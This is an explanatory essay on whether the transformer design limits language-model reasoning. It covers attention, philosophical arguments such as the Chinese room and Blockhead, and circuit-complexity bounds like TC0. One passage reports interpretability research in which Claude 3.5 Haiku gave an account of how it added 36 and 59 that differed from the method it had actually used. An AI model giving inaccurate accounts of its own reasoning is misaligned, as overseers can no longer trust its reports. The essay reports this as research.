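# Whether the architecture of language models limits their reasoning: the arguments, the capability tests and the comparison with human limits

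## How a language model works and what the argument against it says

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to write software, answer medical questions and, lately, do research mathematics. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether any of this is reasoning. One camp argues that it isn't, because engineers know what parts a model has, the parts are simple, and none of them looks like thought.

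### One prompt through the network

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the company Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continues with "Austin". Like nearly all current language models, Claude is a transformer, a neural network design from 2017. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the full design of a current family of open models built by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. To give a sense of scale, the sizes below are for the largest model in that family.

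The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token. The software splits rarer words, and not always in sensible places. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-4 received "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics", and that GPT-3 received 940 as one token but 941 as two, which helps explain why early models struggled with arithmetic. K2-Horizon has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The Dallas prompt is about ten tokens long.

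Each token then becomes a vector, here a list of 6,144 numbers. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The network also needs information about word order. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the textbook version, which adds a second vector for the token's position. K2-Horizon instead adds position information in the next step.

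The next step, attention, moves information between positions. The network multiplies the vector at each position by matrices of learned numbers to produce three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The weight that position i gives to position j is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), where qᵢ is the query at i, kⱼ is the key at j, and d is their length. The weights for each position add up to 1. Position i then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In a model that generates text, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the vector at the final "is" can include information from "capital" and "Dallas". Several attention heads, each with its own set of matrices, do this in parallel.

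A feed-forward step follows attention and processes each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, sets any negative numbers to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Attention and the feed-forward step both add their results to the existing vector instead of overwriting it, so information builds up as the vector passes through the model.

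An attention step and a feed-forward step together make one layer, and K2-Horizon has 61 layers. Most of them contain 192 alternative feed-forward networks. The model selects eight of these for each token, so it uses only about 24 billion of its 376 billion internal weights on a given token. It uses the same number of layers for hard and easy questions.

Finally, the network turns the last position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Everything up to this point is deterministic arithmetic. The software then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the longer text through the network again. Each run through all the layers, called a pass, yields one token, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes.

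### Training, written steps and tools

The numbers in the matrices, called weights, start out random. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. K2-Horizon went through 15.1 trillion tokens this way. People wrote only part of the text; the K2 Team generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining its models. A further stage on 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens extended the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, to about 512,000 tokens.

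Reinforcement learning comes next and has a different objective. The model attempts a task, perhaps with a search engine or a sandbox where it can run code. A verifier scores the outcome, and training adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because software can often check the answer. The common remark that a language model has only learned to predict the next word therefore describes pretraining but leaves out later training. A critic can still object that if the verifier scores only the outcome, a bad method that reaches the correct answer gets the same score as a good one.

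The weights stay fixed after training, but the text in the context window can still change. Chain of thought uses this by having the model write intermediate steps before its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* traces it to a 2022 prompting trick: models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained worked examples or just asked them to think step by step. With its o1 model in 2024, OpenAI began training models to write such steps unasked. Models that do this are now called "reasoning models", and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes them as models that "show their working". They have no new component. They run the same loop for longer before answering, and each step they write becomes input to the passes that follow. This changes what the network can compute. Kolaitis and Sengupta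 cite proofs that transformers with a chain of thought are strictly more powerful than transformers without one.

Tools extend the loop to software outside the network. The model writes a search query or a short program in an agreed format, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the context window as text. The software can also pass the request to another model.

### Three things that "the model" can mean

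When people say that "the model" can or cannot do something, they may mean a single pass through the network, which produces one token. They may also mean the network running in its loop, which can write a chain of thought up to the limit of the context window. Or they may mean a whole system in which one or more models run code, look things up and have their work checked. Many disputes about reasoning depend on which of these the speaker means.

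*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Farajtabar and other researchers at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised in controlled steps. Past a certain difficulty, accuracy collapsed completely. Shortly before that point, the models began to write less, although they had tokens left. One objection was that the models had to do everything in text, so the test measured that restriction as much as the models' ability. But this objection concerns systems with tools, and the Apple team tested models with a chain of thought but no tools. The collapse could be real for those models and irrelevant to systems with tools. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

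Models can also get credit for work that other software did. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a persistent critic of claims about machine reasoning, told the magazine that the best systems succeed partly because conventional software guides and verifies their output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for instance, relies on Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. But according to Bubeck, the OpenAI model that solved a well-known open problem in geometry in 2026 did so in its chain of thought, without Lean.

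### The argument in premises

Stripped down, the case against machine reasoning runs as follows:

1. A language model consists of certain parts and nothing else.
2. A whole can do only what its parts do.
3. Reasoning is not among the things that these parts do.
4. Therefore a language model cannot reason.

Premise 2 can be read in two ways. It could mean that a whole can do only what some part does by itself, which is false of most machines, since no single gear in a clock tells the time. Or it could mean that a whole can do only what its parts make possible in combination. That is true and nearly trivial, but premise 3 would then have to rule out every possible combination, and examining the parts one by one will not do that.

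CounterPunch's *Why AI Doesn't Think, Cannot Reason, Isn't Intelligent* (2026) gives a blunt popular version of the argument. It describes AI as "a bundle of algorithms" and compares it to a car that somebody has pointed at a cliff with a stone on the gas pedal. The car does not drive itself over the edge, and in the article's view an algorithm of three hundred steps likewise only carries out its programmer's plan, so any reasoning in the output is the programmer's. This argument fits a trained network less well than a program written line by line, because the people who built K2-Horizon wrote a training procedure, not the steps that lead from Dallas to Austin.

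Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, makes a more careful version of the argument. A model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window amounts to a Markov kernel, a rule that gives the probability of each next token for every possible context. Rewording a problem without changing its logical content should not change the conclusion, but training a model to match the statistics of text does not enforce this. Højer infers that when a model does behave consistently, it is reproducing regularities in its data, and that such systems are not "genuine reasoners". The premises support only the weaker claim that nothing guarantees consistency. A model could lack the guarantee and still be consistent on nearly every problem.

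Different versions of the argument rest on five features of language models: simple parts, fixed depth, step-by-step generation, training text and memory. The first objection is that multiplying matrices or predicting tokens is the wrong kind of activity to amount to reasoning. The second is more technical: a fixed number of layers allows only so many operations in sequence, and some problems need more. The third is that each token stays in the text once written, so errors accumulate. The fourth is that a model can only recombine what its training text contained. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), for example, claims that a model's inference is "purely statistical" and looks like reasoning because the training data are full of human explanations. It says "fire" follows "smoke" because the two words often appear together in the data. The fifth is that a model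 with frozen weights and a limited context window has nowhere to keep what it works out.

These versions of the argument can succeed or fail independently. Fixed depth limits what a model can compute in a single pass, and that limit can be studied with mathematical proofs. Only experiments can settle the claim about training text, because it concerns what a particular network has learned.

Defenders of the models usually give one of two replies. The first is that we should find out whether a system can reason by testing it on problems that require reasoning. If it solves them, the argument above has a false premise, even if nobody can yet say which. The second is that people also reason under tight limits of working memory and attention, and nobody concludes that people cannot reason. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, extends the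 comparison to the underlying mechanisms, arguing that at the level where a model is a predictor of tokens, a person is a predictor of sense data.

### Two definitions of reasoning

Both sides also need to define reasoning, and they often mean different things by it. Under a definition by results, a system reasons if it reaches sound conclusions through linked steps, whatever produces the steps. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses a broad definition of this kind, the ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from available knowledge. A definition by process also requires the system to reach its conclusions in the right way. Højer's survey of the literature arrives at roughly this kind of definition, describing reasoning as thinking about a matter logically and systematically in order to make an inference.

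In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block gave the classic reason for caring about how a system produces its answers. He imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, whose programmers have stored in advance a sensible answer to anything a judge could ask. In conversation, it is indistinguishable from an adult human. According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers broadly agree that it would not be intelligent, because it only looks up stored answers.

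Real models are harder to classify. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets to "Austin" by tracing which internal patterns of activity influenced which others during a single pass. Patterns associated with Dallas activated patterns associated with Texas, and these, together with patterns for "capital", raised the probability of "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas patterns and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model really used an intermediate step, though a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside it. The team gained satisfying insight from the tracing method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes.

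When the same model added 36 and 59, however, the method it described was not the one it had used. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92 while another worked out that it must end in 5, and the two combined to give the correct answer, 95. Asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. These written steps are valid and reach the correct answer, which is enough if reasoning is defined by results. They don't count under the process definition, because they did not produce the answer. It is a separate question whether the hidden method deserves credit in its own right, as a slightly odd but workable way to add.

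The choice of definition has practical consequences. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, illustrates them with the story of Clever Hans in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever he could not see the questioner or the questioner did not know the answer, because he was responding to unconscious cues in people's faces. Knowing how Hans reached his correct answers made it possible to predict when he would fail. Mitchell therefore wants AI systems to give right answers for the right reasons, so that people know when to trust them. Bubeck thinks it more productive to talk about what the models can do.

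The evidence that bears on premise 3 depends on how reasoning is defined. If reasoning is defined by results, repeated success on unfamiliar problems is direct evidence against the premise. If it is defined by process, test scores alone cannot refute the premise. A description of the architecture cannot establish it either, because the same layers could implement a lookup table or a two-step inference that goes through Texas.

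## From simple parts to the whole system

Critics who argue from a model's simple parts usually say that it is "just" predicting the next token or "just" multiplying matrices. Federico Nanni, a senior research data scientist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, made a typical version of this argument in 2026 in Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*. Nanni accepted that a model told to think step by step often gets the right answer, but objected to the process, calling it a trick that is "still just next-token prediction dressed up as a chain of thought". Peiyang Song, a co-author of the survey of reasoning failures that prompted the article, was more cautious, telling Live Science that neural networks are clearly part of the route to human-level AI, but that making them bigger probably won't remove every failure.

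### Leibniz's mill, Lovelace's engine and Searle's room

The argument is much older than language models. In the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing against one another and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz took this to show that no mechanism could explain perception. But a visitor inside an enlarged pocket calculator would see only switches opening and closing, and nothing that explained a square root, even though the calculator can compute one. Our ability to picture a mechanism doing something is a poor guide to whether it will do it. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, recalls that before large language models existed, it was hard to imagine next-token prediction producing anything that could write and reason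 as well as they do.

In 1843, Ada Lovelace objected that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. CounterPunch's point about the programmer's three hundred steps is a modern version of this objection. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) answered a similar one. If engineers equip a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, he wrote, then "the intelligence it exhibits is its own", just as people's intelligence is their own even if they owe most of it to their parents.

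The most famous modern version is the Chinese room. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and sends back other characters, which the people outside read as fluent answers. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

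The usual answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. The man in the room is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and nobody claims that the processor understands Chinese. If anything does, it is the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle responded that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word. Defenders of the systems reply answer that Searle assumes what he needs to prove, that the man would be aware of any understanding in the memorised program. Philosophers still disagree about which side is right.

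People still make much the same argument today. According to RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ ніколи не зможе мислити як людина* ("AI will never be able to think like a human"), the computer scientist Peter Denning holds that current models only manipulate words and do not grasp the human experience behind them.

Even if this is right about understanding, it does not settle the question of reasoning. The room is assumed to give good answers, so the thought experiment doesn't predict that a model will fail at anything. Some reasoning also doesn't seem to require understanding meaning. Logicians designed formal proofs so that anyone could check each step by its form alone, which is why a program like Lean can check them.

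### Two fallacies

The fallacy of composition is the mistake of assuming that a whole must share the properties of its parts. A person can lift each brick in a house with one hand, but not the whole house. The inference does work for some properties, such as being made of steel, which a machine must be if all its parts are.

Millière and Buckner describe a related mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy. A critic commits it by inferring that a system lacks an ability because that ability doesn't appear in a low-level description of the whole system. It would be silly to conclude that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that brains cannot think because brain activity is a collection of neurons firing.

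They also say that to make such an argument valid, the critic needs evidence that no system that fits the low-level description can have the ability in question. The argument that a piano cannot hold a note at constant volume meets this condition, because the sound of a struck string always fades, whatever the pianist does.

The piano example shows only that the critic's inference fails. It isn't evidence that language models reason, just as the fact that pianos can produce harmony doesn't mean that a given pianist is producing any.

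### A worked example: exclusive-or

The exclusive-or function from computer science shows how an argument from parts to whole can fail and how it can succeed. The function takes two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

A threshold gate is a very simple model of a neuron. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. No single threshold gate can compute exclusive-or.

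- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so t must be greater than 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so a must be at least t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so b must be at least t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so a + b must be less than t.

But if a and b are each at least t, then a + b is at least 2t, which is more than t because t is positive. So no choice of weights satisfies all four conditions.

Three threshold gates in two layers can compute the XOR of two inputs. In the first layer, an OR gate detects whether at least one input is 1, and an AND gate detects whether both are. An output gate then subtracts the AND result from the OR result.

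| x | y | OR gate: x + y ≥ 1 | AND gate: x + y ≥ 2 | Output gate: OR − AND ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The circuit can compute exclusive-or even though none of its gates does so alone, so we can't infer a circuit's limits just from the limits of its individual gates.

Now suppose the builder may use only AND and OR gates, in any number and any arrangement. Both gates are monotone, which means that changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. A circuit made of monotone gates is also monotone, because when one of its inputs rises, the output of each gate along the way can only rise or stay the same. Exclusive-or is not monotone, since its output falls from 1 to 0 when its inputs go from 1 and 0 to 1 and 1. So no circuit of this kind can compute it. The proof doesn't apply to the three-gate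 circuit because its output gate gives the AND result a negative weight, which allows a rising input to lower the output.

The monotone argument works because it establishes that every part has a certain property, that any combination of such parts keeps the property, and that nothing with the property can do the task. A critic making the same kind of argument about language models needs to establish all three claims.

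The claim that a language model is "just matrix multiplication" is wrong because the network does more than multiply vectors by fixed matrices. If it did only that, the objection would be strong. Any chain of such multiplications is equivalent to multiplying by one matrix, so extra layers would add nothing. The network would also be linear, meaning that its output for the sum of two inputs is always the sum of its outputs for each. A linear network that gives 1 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1) must give 2 for (1, 1), so it can't compute exclusive-or, which requires 0 there.

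But the slogan leaves out the operation that removes the limit. Even in its simplest form, a transformer's feed-forward step sets negative numbers to zero between its two multiplications, which is enough to compute exclusive-or as max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x).

Computing exclusive-or is far simpler than reasoning, but the example shows that a good argument against the models must identify a limit that still holds when the parts are combined. A transformer's fixed depth is one such limit, because a single pass contains the same number of layers whatever the weights are.

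### What "just predicting the next token" leaves open

The other slogan describes the form of a model's output and puts almost no limit on the content. The probability of any text equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. So for any source of text, including a mathematician writing proofs, some set of next-token probabilities would reproduce its output exactly. A particular network may be unable to compute those probabilities because of its size, depth or training, and a critic who claims this has to specify which of these is the cause.

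Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Deflating Deflationism*. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be treated as a logic problem. Training on next-token prediction therefore includes many reasoning tasks, although a model may not learn to reason from them.

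They also propose two tests for any attempt to explain away an apparent mental ability. The low-level explanation must be incompatible with the mental one, and it must be the better of the two. Most people think that a neurological account of someone working out a restaurant bill is compatible with saying that the person did arithmetic. A critic who thinks that the two kinds of explanation are incompatible only for machines needs to explain why.

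Sometimes they do compete. A model that reports having conscious experiences was trained on many human reports of such experiences, which plausibly explains its report even if it has no experiences. The nearest equivalent for reasoning would be a model that had memorised the solution to a problem it appeared to work out. Memorisation would be a good debunking explanation, but showing it takes evidence about the particular model and problem.

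The slogan is also a poor explanation. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. The baseball model can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but is not much help with whisking an egg. Since both models predict tokens, that fact cannot explain the difference. They add that a critic who insists on the lowest-level description should not even call the model a next-token predictor, but a number cruncher that has nothing to do with words.

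Their own reason for stopping at a higher level is that a thing's function can change as it develops. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it for play. In the same way, further training to answer questions turns a token predictor into a question answerer. This argument is weaker than the one about baseball, because we can't tell from a thing's function how well the thing performs it.

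A more general diagnosis draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves. The algorithmic level concerns how the system solves it, including the representations it uses and the steps it performs on them. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. Kelly applies this scheme to language models in *Beyond Pattern Matching*. Next-token prediction belongs to the computational level and matrix multiplication on computer chips to the implementation level, so describing a model in these terms leaves out its algorithm. Kelly compares this to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river carved this valley and not another.

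This leaves out the differences between algorithms that solve the same problem, and a definition of reasoning by process is about those differences. For the sum 36 + 59 from the previous section, Claude 3.5 Haiku's two pathways, the school method and a look-up table that stores the answer all produce 95, but by different algorithms. Kelly argues that the models encode patterns of reasoning without standing in a reasoner's relation to evidence, and does not conclude that they are reasoners.

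Defenders of language models often cite the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 paper "More Is Different" argued that knowing the laws governing a system's parts is not enough to understand the whole. *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, applies this argument to social media posts that dismiss the models as "fancy autocomplete". It argues that, by the same logic, a human being is "a wet bag of atoms", which is accurate but tells us nothing interesting about people.

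But rocks also consist of atoms, and nobody thinks they reason. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) make Anderson's idea more precise. They call a property emergent if a shorter, higher-level description can be used to predict the system's behaviour without tracking its parts. For example, engineers can predict a fluid's flow from bulk quantities such as pressure without following individual molecules.

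To show emergence in a language model, a researcher would therefore need evidence of such compressed descriptions inside the network, as well as good performance. Even then, they distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator has many capabilities, but it cannot draw analogies between them or adapt one to a new purpose. They regard emergent intelligence in language models as unproven. Anderson's idea rebuts a bad argument against machine reasoning, but it is not evidence that machines can reason.

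### Block's look-up table

Critics have a better rejoinder. They can grant that a whole may do what none of its parts can, and then ask whether behaving correctly is enough to count as reasoning. Ned Block devised Blockhead, the imaginary machine described in the previous section, to raise this question.

Block set out to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He imagined a very large team of programmers going through every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because people can type only so many letters in that time. The programmers keep the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and store them in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence,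 picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

The machine satisfies the definition, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He does not commit the fallacy of composition, because he bases this judgment on how the whole machine works. If the machine makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and stored it. Block compares the machine to a man whose brilliant chess moves are no evidence that he is good at chess, because he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

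Block denied intelligence only to systems that produce their behaviour in certain ways. He was happy to call Martians intelligent even if their psychology turned out to be very different from ours. His example is still a problem for anyone who wants to judge reasoning by behaviour alone, because two systems could give identical answers to every question when only one of them reasons. A defender of that view can define reasoning by its results and accept that the table reasons, but few people want to.

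In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) comes close to accepting this. If a computer program can model a human mind, other software could in principle convert that program into a table without a team of writers. The table would then be an optimised version of an intelligent program, and McDermott argues that we could not dismiss the possibility that it was intelligent too. But the chess example suggests that, however the table was made, something else worked out the replies before the judge asked anything.

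The more common reply is that the table could not exist. Block himself estimated the number of conversations at around 10¹⁵⁰⁰, more than the particles in the universe. McDermott, who allows longer remarks, calculates about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. Block responded that he was refuting a claim about what intelligence is, so a logically possible counterexample is enough. If his opponents add that an intelligent system must avoid such an explosion in size, they are imposing a condition on its inner workings, which concedes his point.

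This is a convincing response to a definition. But most people want to know whether some actual machine is intelligent, and for that question the size of the table matters a great deal. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, shows that a long enough conversation can rule out a table. Physicists' estimates suggest that the universe can store at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information, which Shieber generously rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2⁶⁷⁰, or slightly more than 10²⁰⁰, plausible texts of 670 characters. That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. A machine that can cope with arbitrary conversations longer than this is not looking up its answers in a table, because a table that large would not fit in the universe.

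A judge can only sample a machine's conversations, but the risk of being fooled by luck shrinks quickly as the sample grows. Shieber calculates that a machine able to respond sensibly to less than half of all possible conversations would have about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of succeeding in three quarters of a thousand randomly chosen ones.

The same arithmetic shows that a language model isn't literally a Blockhead. If English carries one bit of information per character, there are about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, plausible English prompts of a hundred characters. K2-Horizon has 376 billion weights, so it can't store a separate answer to each. Rothschild adds that the world doesn't contain enough training text for models to produce most of their answers by copying.

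That still leaves open what the models are doing instead. Block thought that some compact machines, which need no gigantic table, would also lack intelligence. He imagined a computer that simulates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. He thought it would not be intelligent, because it would only be computing trajectories. This example is much less persuasive than the table. The computer would reproduce everything that happens in the person's brain during reasoning, and "only computing trajectories" sounds a lot like the redescription fallacy.

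A more practical difficulty is that Shieber's argument assumes questions drawn at random from all possible conversations, and real tests of language models do not choose questions this way. An exam with a thousand published questions could be passed with a table of only a thousand rows, which would fit on a phone. Block also suggested that a hybrid machine might converse as well as most people by combining a modest number of stored exchanges with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords. The size of the universe would not rule out such a machine. Millière and Buckner therefore treat Blockhead as a null hypothesis, a default explanation that researchers should try to refute with evidence about what models do with new problems and how they do it.

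## What a single pass through the network can compute

A language model that is not a look-up table could still be a weak kind of computer, and critics support this possibility with theorems about a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Their argument has the same form as the one about monotone gates: each layer has a certain property, stacking the layers preserves it, and nothing with that property can do certain tasks. Computer scientists have proved the claims about layers, but the claim about tasks is still a conjecture in most cases.

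### Five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps two of them at a time, n times in all. A text lists the swaps, and the model must give the final order. There are 120 possible orders, so if each has its own token, the model can answer in a single pass. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal call this kind of problem, where the model must work out the final state from a series of updates, state tracking. Following a chess game from its list of moves is another example.

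A network can follow the cups through more swaps in a single pass than it has layers. The intuition behind the fixed-depth objection is that the network must follow the cups one swap at a time, with each layer handling one swap. The 61 layers of K2-Horizon could then handle at most 61 swaps.

Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement. For example, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 moves the cup in place 1 to place 3 and shifts the other two one place to the left. A network can compute this rearrangement without first computing where the cups were before the two swaps. In one round, it can therefore merge swaps 1 and 2, swaps 3 and 4, and so on at the same time, which turns 64 swaps into 32 rearrangements. Further rounds leave 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. In general, n swaps take about log₂(n) rounds, which is 6 for 64 swaps and 20 for a million.

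The number of rounds still grows slowly with n, while the number of layers stays the same. But Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) explain in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that two tallies are enough to track three cups: whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and how far the cups have rotated, counted modulo 3. A network can compute both in a fixed number of steps, however long the list is. Nobody has found such a shortcut for five cups, and complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that one exists.

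### Circuits and classes

In this theory, a circuit is a set of connected gates with no loops. A circuit's size means how many gates it has. Its depth means how many gates a signal passes through on the longest route across the circuit, which is also the number of steps the circuit takes if gates work in parallel. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. Theorists usually require that a simple program can generate the whole family. Otherwise a designer could wire in the answers to problems that no computer can solve.

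Four classes of problem matter most here:

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. A gate may have any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow only as a polynomial in n, such as n³.
- TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. These enable a circuit to count.
- NC1 allows the depth to grow in proportion to log n, but limits each gate to two inputs.
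- P contains everything that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is polynomial in n.

Each class contains the ones before it. Theorists have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0, because no AC0 circuit can compute a majority. They have not proved that NC1 is larger than TC0. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, as of August 2026 researchers did not even know whether TC0 equals P.

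The pairing method puts the five-cup problem in NC1. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that any other problem in NC1 can be translated into it, which makes it among the hardest problems in the class. If a family of constant-depth threshold circuits could follow five cups through any number of swaps, such circuits could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Most theorists think the two classes are different.

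Constant depth does not prevent a transformer from adding numbers with several digits, because addition is in AC0. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) wrongly lists such addition among the things a transformer of fixed depth cannot do. A carry can travel through many columns, but a circuit can check every column at once. A column receives a carry exactly when the digits in some column to its right add up to 10 or more and those in every column between add up to at least 9. Given the column sums, this check takes one layer of ANDs and one OR. Multiplication is also possible at constant depth, in TC0. When a model gets long sums wrong, the cause must therefore lie in its training, its tokens or its particular size.

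### Why a single pass stays inside TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognise only languages in TC0. A language here is a set of texts, and a transformer recognises it if it accepts those texts and rejects all others. The result also applies when the transformer chooses one token from a vocabulary.

The theorem assumes that the numbers inside the network have a precision proportional to log n bits. For a text of 512,000 tokens, log₂(n) is about 19, which is not far from the 16 or 32 bits that real models use. The theorem also assumes that the model answers without intermediate steps. It doesn't cover a model that generates such steps and reads them back, and with enough of them a model can solve problems outside TC0.

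The proof converts the transformer into a circuit one layer at a time. Some operations involve only one or two positions, such as comparing a query with a key or carrying out the feed-forward step. Their inputs have c·log₂(n) bits for some constant c, and so at most n^c possible values. A circuit of depth 3 can store such an operation as a table, with an AND gate to detect each possible input and an OR gate for each bit of the output. The full circuit performs these operations for all positions and pairs of positions in parallel, which makes it wider but no deeper.

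Attention also has to add up n weighted values, which requires gates that can count. Threshold gates can add n numbers of this precision at a constant depth, which Merrill and Sabharwal write as d⊕. A layer then has a depth of 9 + 2d⊕, and a transformer with d layers has a depth of 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d, regardless of the length of the text. For 61 layers, that is 552 + 122d⊕.

This circuit is far too large to build. K2-Horizon's vectors contain 6,144 numbers, so at 16 bits each, a table covering every possible vector would have 2^98,304 rows, far more than Blockhead's. The theorem allows a table this large because the vectors, and therefore the table, do not get longer as the text does. The theorem describes how the computation grows with the length of the text and gives no useful estimate of its size.

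Using more precise numbers does not lift the bound. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024), by David Chiang, extends it to levels of precision far beyond anything practical. If the number of bits stays constant as the text grows, the limit drops to AC0, as Kolaitis and Sengupta report. Making the network wider does not lift the bound either, as long as the width grows only as a polynomial in n.

Asking the model many times and taking a vote does not get around this limit either. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem in which the model must say which of two targets a point in a network is connected to. A majority vote over polynomially many answers, each written in a constant number of tokens, is still a TC0 computation. If TC0 does not contain all of L, the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length, then the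 vote does hardly better than a coin toss on long enough inputs.

Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism. A transformer processes all the positions in a text in parallel, and this made it successful because companies can train it quickly on enormous amounts of data. Merrill and Sabharwal conjecture that any equally parallel design will have similar limits. If they are right, the critics have found a limit that engineers can't easily remove without making the design less parallel.

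### From asymptotic limits to real texts

The TC0 theorem is asymptotic, meaning it concerns what happens as n grows without bound. If TC0 and NC1 are different, then every transformer has some number of swaps beyond which it cannot always answer correctly in one pass. The theorem doesn't determine whether that number is a hundred or a trillion.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) later worked out, in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, how many layers a transformer needs for the pairing method. Their construction takes 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. It covers every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading its input once. The cups problem is one of these, with 120 states.

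| Swaps | One swap per layer | Rounds of pairing | Layers in the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 6 | 29 |
| 16,384 | 16,384 | 14 | 61 |
| 512,000 | 512,000 | 19 | 81 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 85 |

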